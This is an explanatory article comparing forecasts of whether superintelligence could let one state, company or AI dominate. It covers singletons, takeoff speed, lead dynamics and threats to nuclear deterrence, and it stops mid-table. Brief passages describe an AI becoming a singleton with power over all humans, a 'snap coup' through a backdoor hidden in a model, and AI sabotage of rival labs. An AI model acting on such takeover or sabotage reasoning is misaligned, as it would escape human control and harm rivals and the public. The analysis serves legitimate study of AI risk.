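# Could one power dominate after superintelligence? Single-leader and multipolar forecasts compared

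## What a decisive power would be, and how forecasts of one are built

Forecasters disagree about whether controlling superintelligence, meaning machines that far outperform people at thinking, could let one power command everyone else. Some expect a single winner. Others expect several states, companies or AI systems to hold one another in check, as great powers have done for much of history. The disagreement matters because a government that expects a single winner has a reason to race for first place, or to stop whoever is about to take it.

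Two levels of machine ability are central to the debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. This is close to the definition used by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the field's vocabulary. Many forecasters expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI because of an intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that results when AI does the research that improves AI. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beats people at all such work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one.

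In late 2026 only a few organisations look able to reach superintelligence first. The strongest publicly available models come from three American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in "Claude Fable 5.2 (max)", ranked Anthropic's newest model first. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail by some months. These comparisons cover only released models, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones they haven't released. Governments have begun to treat AI as a diplomatic matter. Axios (September 2026), in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions", reported that the two countries plan regular talks and a channel for AI incidents.

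### Decisive advantage, singleton and multipolar outcome

Leading in AI is far from ruling the world, and Bostrom calls the threshold between them a decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, gives the 2014 definition as a lead in technology and other strengths large enough to achieve "complete world domination". How large that lead must be depends on how strong the competition is. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. Domination may also require far more than the power to destroy, since an actor that can devastate every rival but cannot survive their retaliation has only a deterrent.

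If somebody gained decisive power, the result would be a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach, but several singletons could coexist if they were too far apart to affect one another.

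Bostrom's examples of the agency at the top include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. A company or an alliance with the same powers would also fit the definition, as would a set of enforced rules. For example, a moral code might tell its followers to favour other followers. Once enough agents accept the code and can monitor one another, the remaining agents do better by joining, and the code can spread until it governs everyone. A singleton could also contain many different independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

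*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 article by Bostrom, defines a singleton as a regime that has solved the major problems of global coordination. Either many people or a narrow interest could steer such a regime, so having one agency at the top does not imply that a few people decide everything. The opposite is a multipolar outcome, in which several states, companies or AI systems hold comparable power long term. Bostrom doubts that such a balance among AI systems would last without a state strong enough to regulate them.

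In 2005 Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. His main evidence was that people have moved from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. Better surveillance and lie detection might continue the trend, while cryptography might hinder it. The trend is weak evidence for any particular takeover, because each earlier unit grew up among competitors and the final step would remove them all. The hypothesis also has no date, so a world federation founded by treaty centuries from now would confirm it as fully as a laboratory taking over in the 2030s.

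### Having an advantage, using it and keeping it

An actor could hold a decisive advantage and never use it. The usual example is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the United States could have turned that monopoly into a singleton by threatening or launching a first strike on the Soviet Union, or by founding a world government with itself at the centre. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares superintelligence to that monopoly and says that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to strike in 1947. It says the temptation might be stronger with AI because the leader could perhaps change a rival regime without bloodshed.

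The parallel assumes that the United States had a decisive advantage and declined to use it, which is uncertain. The early American nuclear arsenal was small, and the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of a large part of its territory and industry to Germany.

Superior force also does not automatically give control. Mateusz points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where a far stronger country failed to install or preserve the government it wanted. A more extreme case is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants, at most a few hundred people with stone-age tools, have violently resisted attempts at contact. Outsiders have little to gain there, as Mateusz concedes, and they have held back mainly because of moral objections to using force. An actor without those objections would need a smaller advantage. The examples are therefore most relevant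 to plans for a democracy to impose its values, and less relevant to a ruthless state or an AI system with no such scruples.

Mateusz also distinguishes two claims that advocates of an AI race tend to merge. The first is that some possible AI technology would give a superpower a decisive advantage. The second is that the United States can build it under present conditions, and soon enough to justify the investment. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, and still believe that AI might destabilise or even overthrow civilisation without reliably letting either side win.

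Keeping power raises the issue of lock-in, a distribution of power or values that becomes practically impossible to reverse. The LessWrong post *what is lock in* compares several definitions. Pablo Stafforini and a co-author call a property of the world locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel, building on Bostrom, calls values locked in if an AGI singleton holds them and they do not change. Riedel's definition is narrower because it covers only a singleton, while a treaty among equals could also prove irreversible.

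AI could remove one of the oldest limits on political rule, that supporters can change their minds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) draws a comparison with constitutions and scriptures, which help institutions survive for centuries partly because people can copy the texts unchanged. A regime that could copy the loyalties of its AI workforce unchanged would have much less reason to fear defection. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists AGI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power and space settlement among the developments that could fix the course of history. The longer paper behind it, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, roughly estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. That figure is one author's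 judgement, and the author claims no confidence that the underlying events will occur.

### Three doctrines about AI and power

Experts disagree about who would win partly because they disagree about what AI will be. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sorted published expert statements into three groups. The table names the people they thought fit a single group fairly cleanly: the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Yann LeCun.

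| Doctrine | Expected power of AI | Human control | Expected result | Clearest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Superintelligence, perhaps within years | The builders keep control | The first actor overpowers all others | Aschenbrenner |
| Extinction | Superintelligence, perhaps within years | Humans lose control | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Yudkowsky |
| Replacement | Automation of much human work | No catastrophic loss of control | States and markets carry on | LeCun |

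Under the dominance doctrine, AI systems first take over AI research, and the leader's progress accelerates until nobody can catch up. The leader then applies its AI to weapons and production. Amadori and colleagues list cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, coordinated drone swarms, defences against nuclear missiles and a surge in factory output. Finally, the leader shuts down every other advanced AI programme, by threat or by force. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage", and warns that China is still in contention. He expects somebody to win and hopes it will be America.

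Some proponents would prefer to avoid a disabling strike. They propose that a coalition of democracies get ahead, then offer its rivals non-interference and a share of the benefits if they accept limits on the technology. Amadori and colleagues observe that a state that wins the race might still lose its constitutional government. Whoever controls the superintelligence could overthrow that government in a "snap coup", for instance through a backdoor that an engineer had hidden in the system.

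Adherents of the extinction doctrine accept most of this reasoning about speed and power. They differ on alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system act on its operators' goals, which they do not expect anyone to solve in time. The two camps often agree that power will concentrate but disagree about who, or what, will hold it. In the extinction forecast, an AI can become the singleton. AI Safety Book's *What is an AI singleton?* defines this as an AI with decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and all humans, and lists a monopoly over development and a fast takeoff among the conditions that favour it.

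Believers in the replacement doctrine expect AI to do a large share of human work without giving any state the means to conquer the rest. Many of them, LeCun included, thought in the mid-2020s that AGI would require new scientific breakthroughs. But the doctrine doesn't depend on slow progress. Amadori and colleagues also include under it essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, both of whom expected very fast progress.

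People do not always fit into one category. Amodei, for example, has written that democracies might turn a temporary lead into a durable advantage, a view that belongs to the dominance doctrine, but he has also put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI at 10 to 25 percent. The categories are therefore better for sorting arguments than for counting supporters. They also omit a world in which several actors control superintelligences of similar strength, although many multipolar forecasts predict one.

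The division could itself cause conflict. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Amadori and colleagues warn that a country convinced of the dominance doctrine might try to stop a rival's AI programme with extreme measures that a country expecting ordinary automation would see as needless provocation.

### Four questions for any forecast

A forecast of one dominant power, or of a lasting balance, has to answer the same four questions:

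1. How large is the lead?
2. How does the lead become control?
3. What can rivals do about it?
4. Would the result last?

Lead time, or how long the second actor needs to reach the first's current position, is the natural measure for the first question, but it is incomplete on its own. *The polarity problem draft* starts from the idea that a single power will emerge if the first power-seeking system gains strength quickly relative to the delay before the second appears, then notes that this leaves open how many other factors matter.

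In a simple model, a lead of a given length matters more when capability grows faster. If capability doubles every *D* months and the leader is *L* months ahead on the same path, the leader is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as the follower. A six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles yearly, and 64 times as capable if it doubles monthly. This ratio stays constant as long as both sides keep the same doubling time. The claim that any small lead becomes insurmountable therefore also requires either that the percentage growth rate keeps rising or that the leader actively holds the follower back. Technological diffusion, the spread of the leader's technology by sale, copying, leaks or theft, shortens the lead.

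A power could gain control in quite different ways. A state might disarm its enemies, an economy might grow until the others hardly matter, or a company might make governments depend on its services. In each case, the forecaster has to say which decisions the leader could dictate and to whom, and market share and benchmark scores are not enough to determine that.

Mateusz expects that an American project aimed at decisive advantage could prompt China to start its own project, hinder the American one or, in the extreme, attack first. The leader is in most danger while its project looks threatening and its defences are incomplete. Weaker actors can also pool resources, steal the technology or retaliate with weapons they already own.

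For one named actor to gain lasting dominance, each of the four stages must have a favourable outcome. If each had a 70 percent chance, given success in the earlier ones, the chance of all four would be 24 percent. A very large lead would raise all four probabilities together, and other contenders would also have some chance of dominating. A multipolar world would last only as long as it avoided every irreversible takeover. If the yearly risk of such a takeover were a constant 1 percent, the balance would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving a century.

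## A single AI project that pulls ahead of its rivals

The most direct way for one power to become dominant is for a single laboratory to pull ahead of its rivals. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the first project to build a machine of about human ability might soon have a far more capable one, and that rivals only months behind might never catch up. The argument depends on the speed of the takeoff, the period in which machines go from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries.

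In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it further. Human engineers supply nearly all the effort early on, but at a crossover point the system itself begins to supply most of it, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter. This begins the intelligence explosion, and progress speeds up unless the remaining improvements become harder just as quickly. Bostrom thought they would probably become easier for a while, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely.

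Whether the leading project can dominate depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the project's lead over its nearest rival. If the takeoff lasts a week and the second project is four months behind, the leader has a superintelligence before the second project's takeoff begins, and can use it to stop every later project. If the takeoff lasts five years, the two projects' takeoffs overlap for most of that time. Bostrom nevertheless thought the leader might gain a decisive advantage without a fast takeoff, because he expected growth after the crossover to be so steep that a lead of a few months would still matter.

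### The rest of the world improves too

Until the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from outside it, through better chips, published research and people trained elsewhere. KatjaGrace (2014) pointed out in *Superintelligence 7* that the rest of the world should therefore be improving about as fast. A lone project could take off only if it began to innovate faster than everybody else combined, and it is hard to see how a small team could do that.

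One estimate in that discussion was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano answered that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that after a 1,000-fold rise it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant objected that a project does not have to outproduce the world, because it could target a small but crucial part of it, such as the armed forces of the northern hemisphere, or steal what others make. Christiano thought such theft was less likely than governments confiscating the assets of a firm that had grown too rich.

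Christiano allowed for one way a small actor could pull far ahead. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity on Earth, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might then hold 90 percent of them by value. He thought this unlikely because the change would have to be both abrupt and unexpected. Investors have since partly anticipated such a change and bid up the prices of chips, researchers and AI companies.

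A related objection is that intelligence consists of many skills that must each be improved separately, so no single discovery could improve them all. This was more persuasive in 2014 than it is now, because developers have since found that one general training process can improve a model at mathematics, programming and medical reasoning together. The objection still partly holds outside software, since laboratory work and manufacturing depend on equipment and experience that a better model does not supply.

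### Kokotajlo's slower takeoff, and his correction

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a single project could come to dominate even without a fast takeoff. He accepted Christiano's expectation that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, with many projects advancing together. He still gave at least a 30 percent chance that one project, or one AI, would become able to take over the world if it chose to.

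Kokotajlo compared militaries from different periods using the Elo rating from chess, in which a 400-point advantage means winning about 90 percent of games. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world in 1910. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He concluded that a state 30 years ahead of all the others could have conquered them. If technology advanced 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead would be between three years and about four months.

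A project could build up such a lead by keeping its discoveries private. In Kokotajlo's toy model, every project chooses whether to publish its discoveries, and each can use all the public ones plus its own private ones. The project with the largest private stock therefore has the most to work with, even though the others together discover far more. This is a reply to the objection that a leader would have to out-innovate the whole world.

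Hoarding discoveries helps a leading project only if they stay secret. Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying would not speed up 10 to 100 times along with the technology, because they depend on people, companies and governments that change slowly. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also did not expect a shortage of money to force the leader to sell its discoveries, since DeepMind's parent company was then covering losses of something like a billion dollars a year. Britain had tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought secrets would leak much more easily from a whole economy than from one AI project.

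A slip weakens Kokotajlo's illustrative scenario. In it, a one-year lead shrinks to six months through spying, sales and leaks, and he equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. His own multipliers give 5 to 50 years, and only the upper part of that range reaches the 30 years he thought necessary.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, he wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 300 private discoveries and the second project makes 100 a year, the lead is three years. If general progress then makes everyone ten times as fast, the same 300 discoveries give a lead of less than four months.

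If every project keeps all its research private, the leader's time lead stays fixed. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they are still three seconds apart on the motorway. If the leader produces only 10 percent of its progress itself and gets the rest from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars, so the distance grows slightly while the time gap shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

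Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he stood by the claim that a lead of a few months to three years would be enough if a project could keep it. When a reader asked whether the ability to conquer depends on the lead in ideas, which does not shrink, rather than the lead in time, Kokotajlo said that it might. He also thought that doing 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a corporation. So the leader's share of total progress matters more than the general speed of progress, and a secretive leader that depends on published work is weaker than it looks.

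### What makes a lead run away

Whether a small lead can grow into control depends on four things: the gap between the leader and the second project, the returns to self-improvement, how long each cycle of improvement takes, and how long it takes to turn capability into control. A long gap and short cycles favor the leader. Whether its advantage then grows, holds steady or fades depends on the returns to self-improvement.

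Feedback alone does not produce an explosion. KatjaGrace asked why anybody should expect an intelligence explosion when money, which people also reinvest to make more, normally grows at a steady rate. To see the difference, let capability *C* grow at the rate *kC*^*p*, where *k* is a constant and *p* describes how strongly existing capability contributes to further progress.

If *p* equals 1, growth is exponential and the ratio between two projects' capabilities stays constant, as in the simple model described earlier. A six-month lead makes the leader 64 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every month, and twice as capable if it doubles every six months. Those ratios are the same ten years later. The absolute gap keeps growing, but the leader's relative advantage comes entirely from its head start.

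If *p* is below 1, the leader's advantage fades. With *p* at one half, a project's capability grows with the square of the time since it started. When the follower has been running for six months and the leader for twelve, the leader is four times as capable. When the follower reaches five years, the leader is only about 1.2 times as capable.

If *p* is above 1, growth is superexponential, meaning the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Suppose *p* equals 2, the leader's first doubling takes six months, and a follower starts on the same path six months later. Each later doubling then takes half as long as the one before.

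| Months since the leader started | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 4 | 1.33 | 3.0 |
| 10.5 | 8 | 1.60 | 5.0 |
| 11.25 | 16 | 1.78 | 9.0 |

Mathematically, the leader's capability becomes infinite at month 12, so the pattern must break before then. If it breaks when the leader reaches 16, the follower reaches 16 six months later and the gap closes. In all of these cases, the follower reaches the leader's current capability in six months unless the leader interferes. A runaway lead increases the leader's advantage during those six months without extending that period.

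The length of each improvement cycle also limits what the leader can do with its head start. Early writers often imagined an AI that rewrote itself in seconds or hours. Training a new frontier model has taken about three to six months, so a leader six months ahead would get through one or two generations before the follower reached the leader's starting point. Engineers can improve the software around a model much faster, and a model that learned continuously would not need to be fully retrained at each step. But new chips, power stations and data centres take months or years to build, however clever the designer is.

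*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper by the philosophers Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms made training about three times as efficient each year, and improvements after the main training run added roughly another factor of three. Together these multiply effective training compute more than 30-fold a year, so by a rough calculation, a project six months ahead would have at least five times as much as its rivals. Without any growth in hardware, the yearly factor would be nine and the project's advantage would be threefold. Compute is only an input to AI, and a model trained with five times as much is not five times as powerful in a war or a market.

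### The gaps in 2026

There is little public evidence of how large the gaps between AI laboratories are in 2026. Artificial Analysis ranks Anthropic's newest released model first, but a ranking does not show how many months the next laboratory would need to catch up.

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. Because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, this lag also gives a rough idea of the gap between the United States and China. It is a poor guide to how their unreleased models compare, since a developer in either country can hold back its best one.

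Secrecy matters because a large gap would probably come from an algorithmic discovery, which a company might use for months before it appeared in any public ranking. Bostrom argued in 2017 that if everybody has the same algorithms, the remaining differences come mainly from computing power and data, which are spread fairly widely. He thought a single company was more likely to gain a big advantage from a critical algorithmic discovery than from owning most of the world's computers.

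One trend suggests that AI progress is speeding up. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before. The figures come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. At the new pace, a project with a six-month lead could complete tasks 2.8 times as long as its rivals could, up from 1.8 times at the old pace. A single change of pace is weak evidence for superexponential growth, since a one-off improvement in method would look the same.

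### How far AI already improves AI

The best direct evidence on self-improvement comes from inside Anthropic. In September 2026 the company estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records and chat messages and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then graded the AI's part in it.

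The grades use a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, devised by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field. At the level just below full autonomy, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Claude worked with full autonomy on none of the tasks measured, but more than 90 percent of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI. Anthropic used its own product to grade its own product, so the results may well be biased in its favor. However, the rise over six months is too steep for moderate bias to explain.

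If Claude instantly did the 26 percent of the work that it leads, and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Help with the remaining tasks would raise that figure, and new bottlenecks would lower it. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at the company. This fits Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a job nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole.

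Judgement may be the hardest part to automate. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that the model matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Models have also become very good at repeating finished research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems reproduced about 20 percent of the results in a benchmark of published papers in 2024 and essentially all of them fifteen months later.

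Bostrom's feedback loop depends most on the ability to invent new training methods, which takes more than choosing a next step or repeating a published result. A laboratory whose AI writes the code while people supply the new ideas has not reached the crossover.

Forethought's researchers have modelled a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI does all of this research and improves algorithms and data while the stock of chips stays the same. Progress accelerates if software efficiency doubles more than once for each doubling of cumulative research effort, and slows down if it doubles less than once. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit more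 than ten years of progress into the same period.

If AI progress ran at three times its earlier pace, a six-month lead would equal eighteen months of progress at the earlier pace. At ten times, it would equal five years. Eighteen months would be a formidable commercial lead, and five years might be a military one if AI progress translated into weapons and factories at the same rate, which the model does not cover. Both figures also assume the follower stays six months behind, but a stolen copy of the leader's AI could remove most of the gap in a day.

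### Using the lead before it runs out

A leader with a six-month window has only that long to turn its capability into control, and many familiar routes to power are too slow. Elections come years apart, and earning enough money to buy up the world's chips or hire away every rival's staff would probably take longer than six months. MacAskill and Moorhouse note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that human decisions and institutions do not speed up with technology. That would slow a leader who needed the cooperation of courts, suppliers or voters, but it would also slow governments trying to stop that leader. They calculate that the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours if events had moved at ten times the historical pace.

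Sabotage is the most plausible quick method. The leader's AI might break into a rival's computers and delete its models, or introduce small errors that ruin a training run without anybody noticing. It might also plant convincing but false research results to waste the rival's time. Success would depend on how much better the leader's AI was at attack than the rival's slightly older AI was at defence. The defenders might hold out against a twofold advantage, particularly if they kept copies offline, but that would be much less certain against a 64-fold advantage.

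The followers can also combine, and a leader that could defeat any one of them might lose to several together. They have an obvious reason to cooperate once the leader's intentions become clear. Kokotajlo thought that a research alliance would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful alliance would in effect be another single project, and could itself gain the decisive advantage. One power would still dominate, but it would be the alliance, with more people in charge.

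Safety work can also use up a project's lead. Bostrom gives the example of a control mechanism that takes six months to design, install and test after the rest of the AI is finished. A project with a two-year lead could do this work and still be ahead, but one with a six-month lead would have to choose between giving up first place and running a superintelligence it might not be able to control.

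## A leader that faces nuclear-armed rivals

An actor with the world's best AI could still have enemies able to destroy its cities. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that together they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 4,012 of them deployed. As long as those weapons remain usable, an AI lead might make an actor rich and unbeatable in conventional war without giving it control over any nuclear-armed state.

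The obstacle is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an enemy's first strike. A state with this ability can devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army, so a weak state can deter a strong one. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival will usually accept more risk than one that wants to expand.

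Economic growth doesn't remove this limit. The security researcher Sam Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power but still have little ability to make it act against its vital interests (*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, 80,000 Hours podcast, 2026). To control such a state, an AI leader would have to destroy its weapons before launch, stop the launch order from getting through, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

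### How a second strike survives

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. The oceans are vast, seawater blocks radar and most other signals, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide because neither crew has detected the other. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which can hide under netting or in tunnels and move at night or under cloud. Missile silos are in known places, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit, and its crew may be able to launch before the enemy's warheads arrive.

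The order to retaliate also has to survive. Lalwani, a former White House technology official, says that the American command network has more than 150 separate systems, and that some states' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister to open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. Soviet engineers built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if the leadership died. The Modern War Institute at West Point says Russia reportedly still maintains it.

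Most of the larger nuclear powers spread their weapons across several kinds of launcher so that one technical breakthrough cannot expose them all. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* lists about 330 land-based intercontinental missiles, 12 submarines with 192 missiles, and 58 strategic bombers. An attacker would have to disable nearly all of them at about the same time.

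### Whether AI could make a first strike affordable

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed case that AI could end this protection. An attacker would have to meet six requirements together: prevent a launch on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that the technical requirements have protected deterrence because they cost too much to meet, and that no law of physics rules them out. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold.

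Much of the argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to counter a weapon relative to what the other side spent to add it. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so missile defence is a poor investment. Defence becomes the better investment if interceptors cost $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, but interceptors would have to become a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold fall would only make the two prices equal, and the attacker could still add cheap decoys.

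Even a tenfold fall in costs is hard to get from Pimpale's own evidence, the financial accounts of the launch companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. These companies spend 28 to 48 percent of their budgets on research and development and another 21 to 22 percent on administration, and AI might do most of that work. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes mostly to production and launch operations. If AI made research, development and administration free but changed nothing else, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold fall would also require cutting production costs by roughly 70 to 80 percent, and Pimpale's forecast does not count on better robots. Some of those savings are plausible, because specialised components often cost far more than their materials, and military products require more paperwork than commercial ones.

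Pimpale's longer article, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, concludes that only the United States or China could attempt such a strike. It treats Russia purely as a potential target because Russia has no significant AI industry.

### Finding and destroying the weapons

AI could help an attacker most by analyzing data. Governments already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can study, and Winter-Levy accepts that software could greatly narrow the search for mobile launchers. Pimpale expects large satellite constellations to expose submarines occasionally and underwater drones to then follow them. Better accuracy would also allow smaller warheads. Pimpale suggests that this could reduce deaths in a strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to consider one.

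Physical limits would still make submarines hard to find. Winter-Levy points out that sound is the main signal that travels far underwater, that the ocean distorts it, and that shipping is making the background noisier while submarines get quieter. Covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, many of them in waters where the defender could destroy or deceive them. He cites the researcher Tom Stefanick's judgement that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

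Defenders also have cheap countermeasures. They can stretch netting over roads, build dummy launchers, or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. The Modern War Institute adds that AI could improve deception, for example by inserting fake images into a satellite feed or by steering drones that imitate a submarine. The attacker would then have less reason to trust its data, even though it had more of it.

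An attacker also needs every part of the search to succeed. Suppose four submarines are at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of finding each one. It would find all four 81 percent of the time, but if the defender had sent twelve, it would find them all only 54 percent of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, since a single breakthrough or a successful trick might expose or hide every submarine at once. Nobody could run a realistic test to find out which had happened. Lalwani asks whether a president told that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty would believe it, and whether he would then risk the country on it.

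From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realised, partly because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. According to Winter-Levy, this advantage never came close to making a disarming strike possible. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, though otherwise pessimistic about deterrence, also gives low odds that destroying weapons alone would defeat it.

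### Disrupting command

Surviving weapons might not matter if the launch order never reached them. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, and the hardest to assess from outside. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that an attacker could hack early-warning systems outright, but expects AI to find flaws that could delay a response or make officials doubt their own sensors.

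An attacker could more realistically delay a rival's decision to retaliate than prevent it permanently. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that an attack on leaders and communications would suppress decisions for minutes or hours, which could give the attacker time to hunt for the remaining weapons. The attacker would still have to find them all before the defender recovered, so command disruption would support the other two methods but could not replace them.

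Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, observe that nuclear weapons are in many ways primitive. The first ones contained no computers, and today's weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly. The systems that transmit orders are more exposed, but an attacker could not rehearse against the real network without risking discovery, and the victim might take the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack. Britain's letters of last resort and Russia's Perimeter system also exist so that retaliation can go ahead after the normal chain of command has failed.

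Goldstein and Salib expect that states afraid of an AI-enabled attack might make retaliation more automatic and let junior officers order it, even though this would raise the risk of an accidental or rogue launch.

### Intercepting what survives

Effective missile defence would let an attacker succeed with an imperfect first strike. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* treats it as what makes a counterforce strike workable. Current defences are far too weak. The article puts the American system at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of success, and proposes a vast expansion that includes interceptors in orbit.

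According to Lalwani, a missile defense system must detect a launch, track possibly hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and destroy them in less than half an hour. Better software could help predict their paths and distinguish warheads from decoys. However, rivals would disguise their missile tests to mislead that software, and decoys are often much cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy mentions an American proposal that might cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

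Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb that arrives by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it is concerned about American missile defence. Fearon adds that a frightened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory in advance. He objects to the reply that a superintelligence would detect the smuggling too, because nobody can discuss policy sensibly if its hypothetical powers have no limit. He assumes that it could not, for example, break the laws of physics, predict random choices, or know information that no sensor has collected.

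### What a 95 percent effective strike would leave

A strike that destroyed 95 percent of an enemy's warheads would be an extraordinary military achievement. The table shows what would remain of the larger arsenals after such a strike.

| Arsenal | Estimated warheads | Left after a 95 percent effective strike |
|---|---|---|
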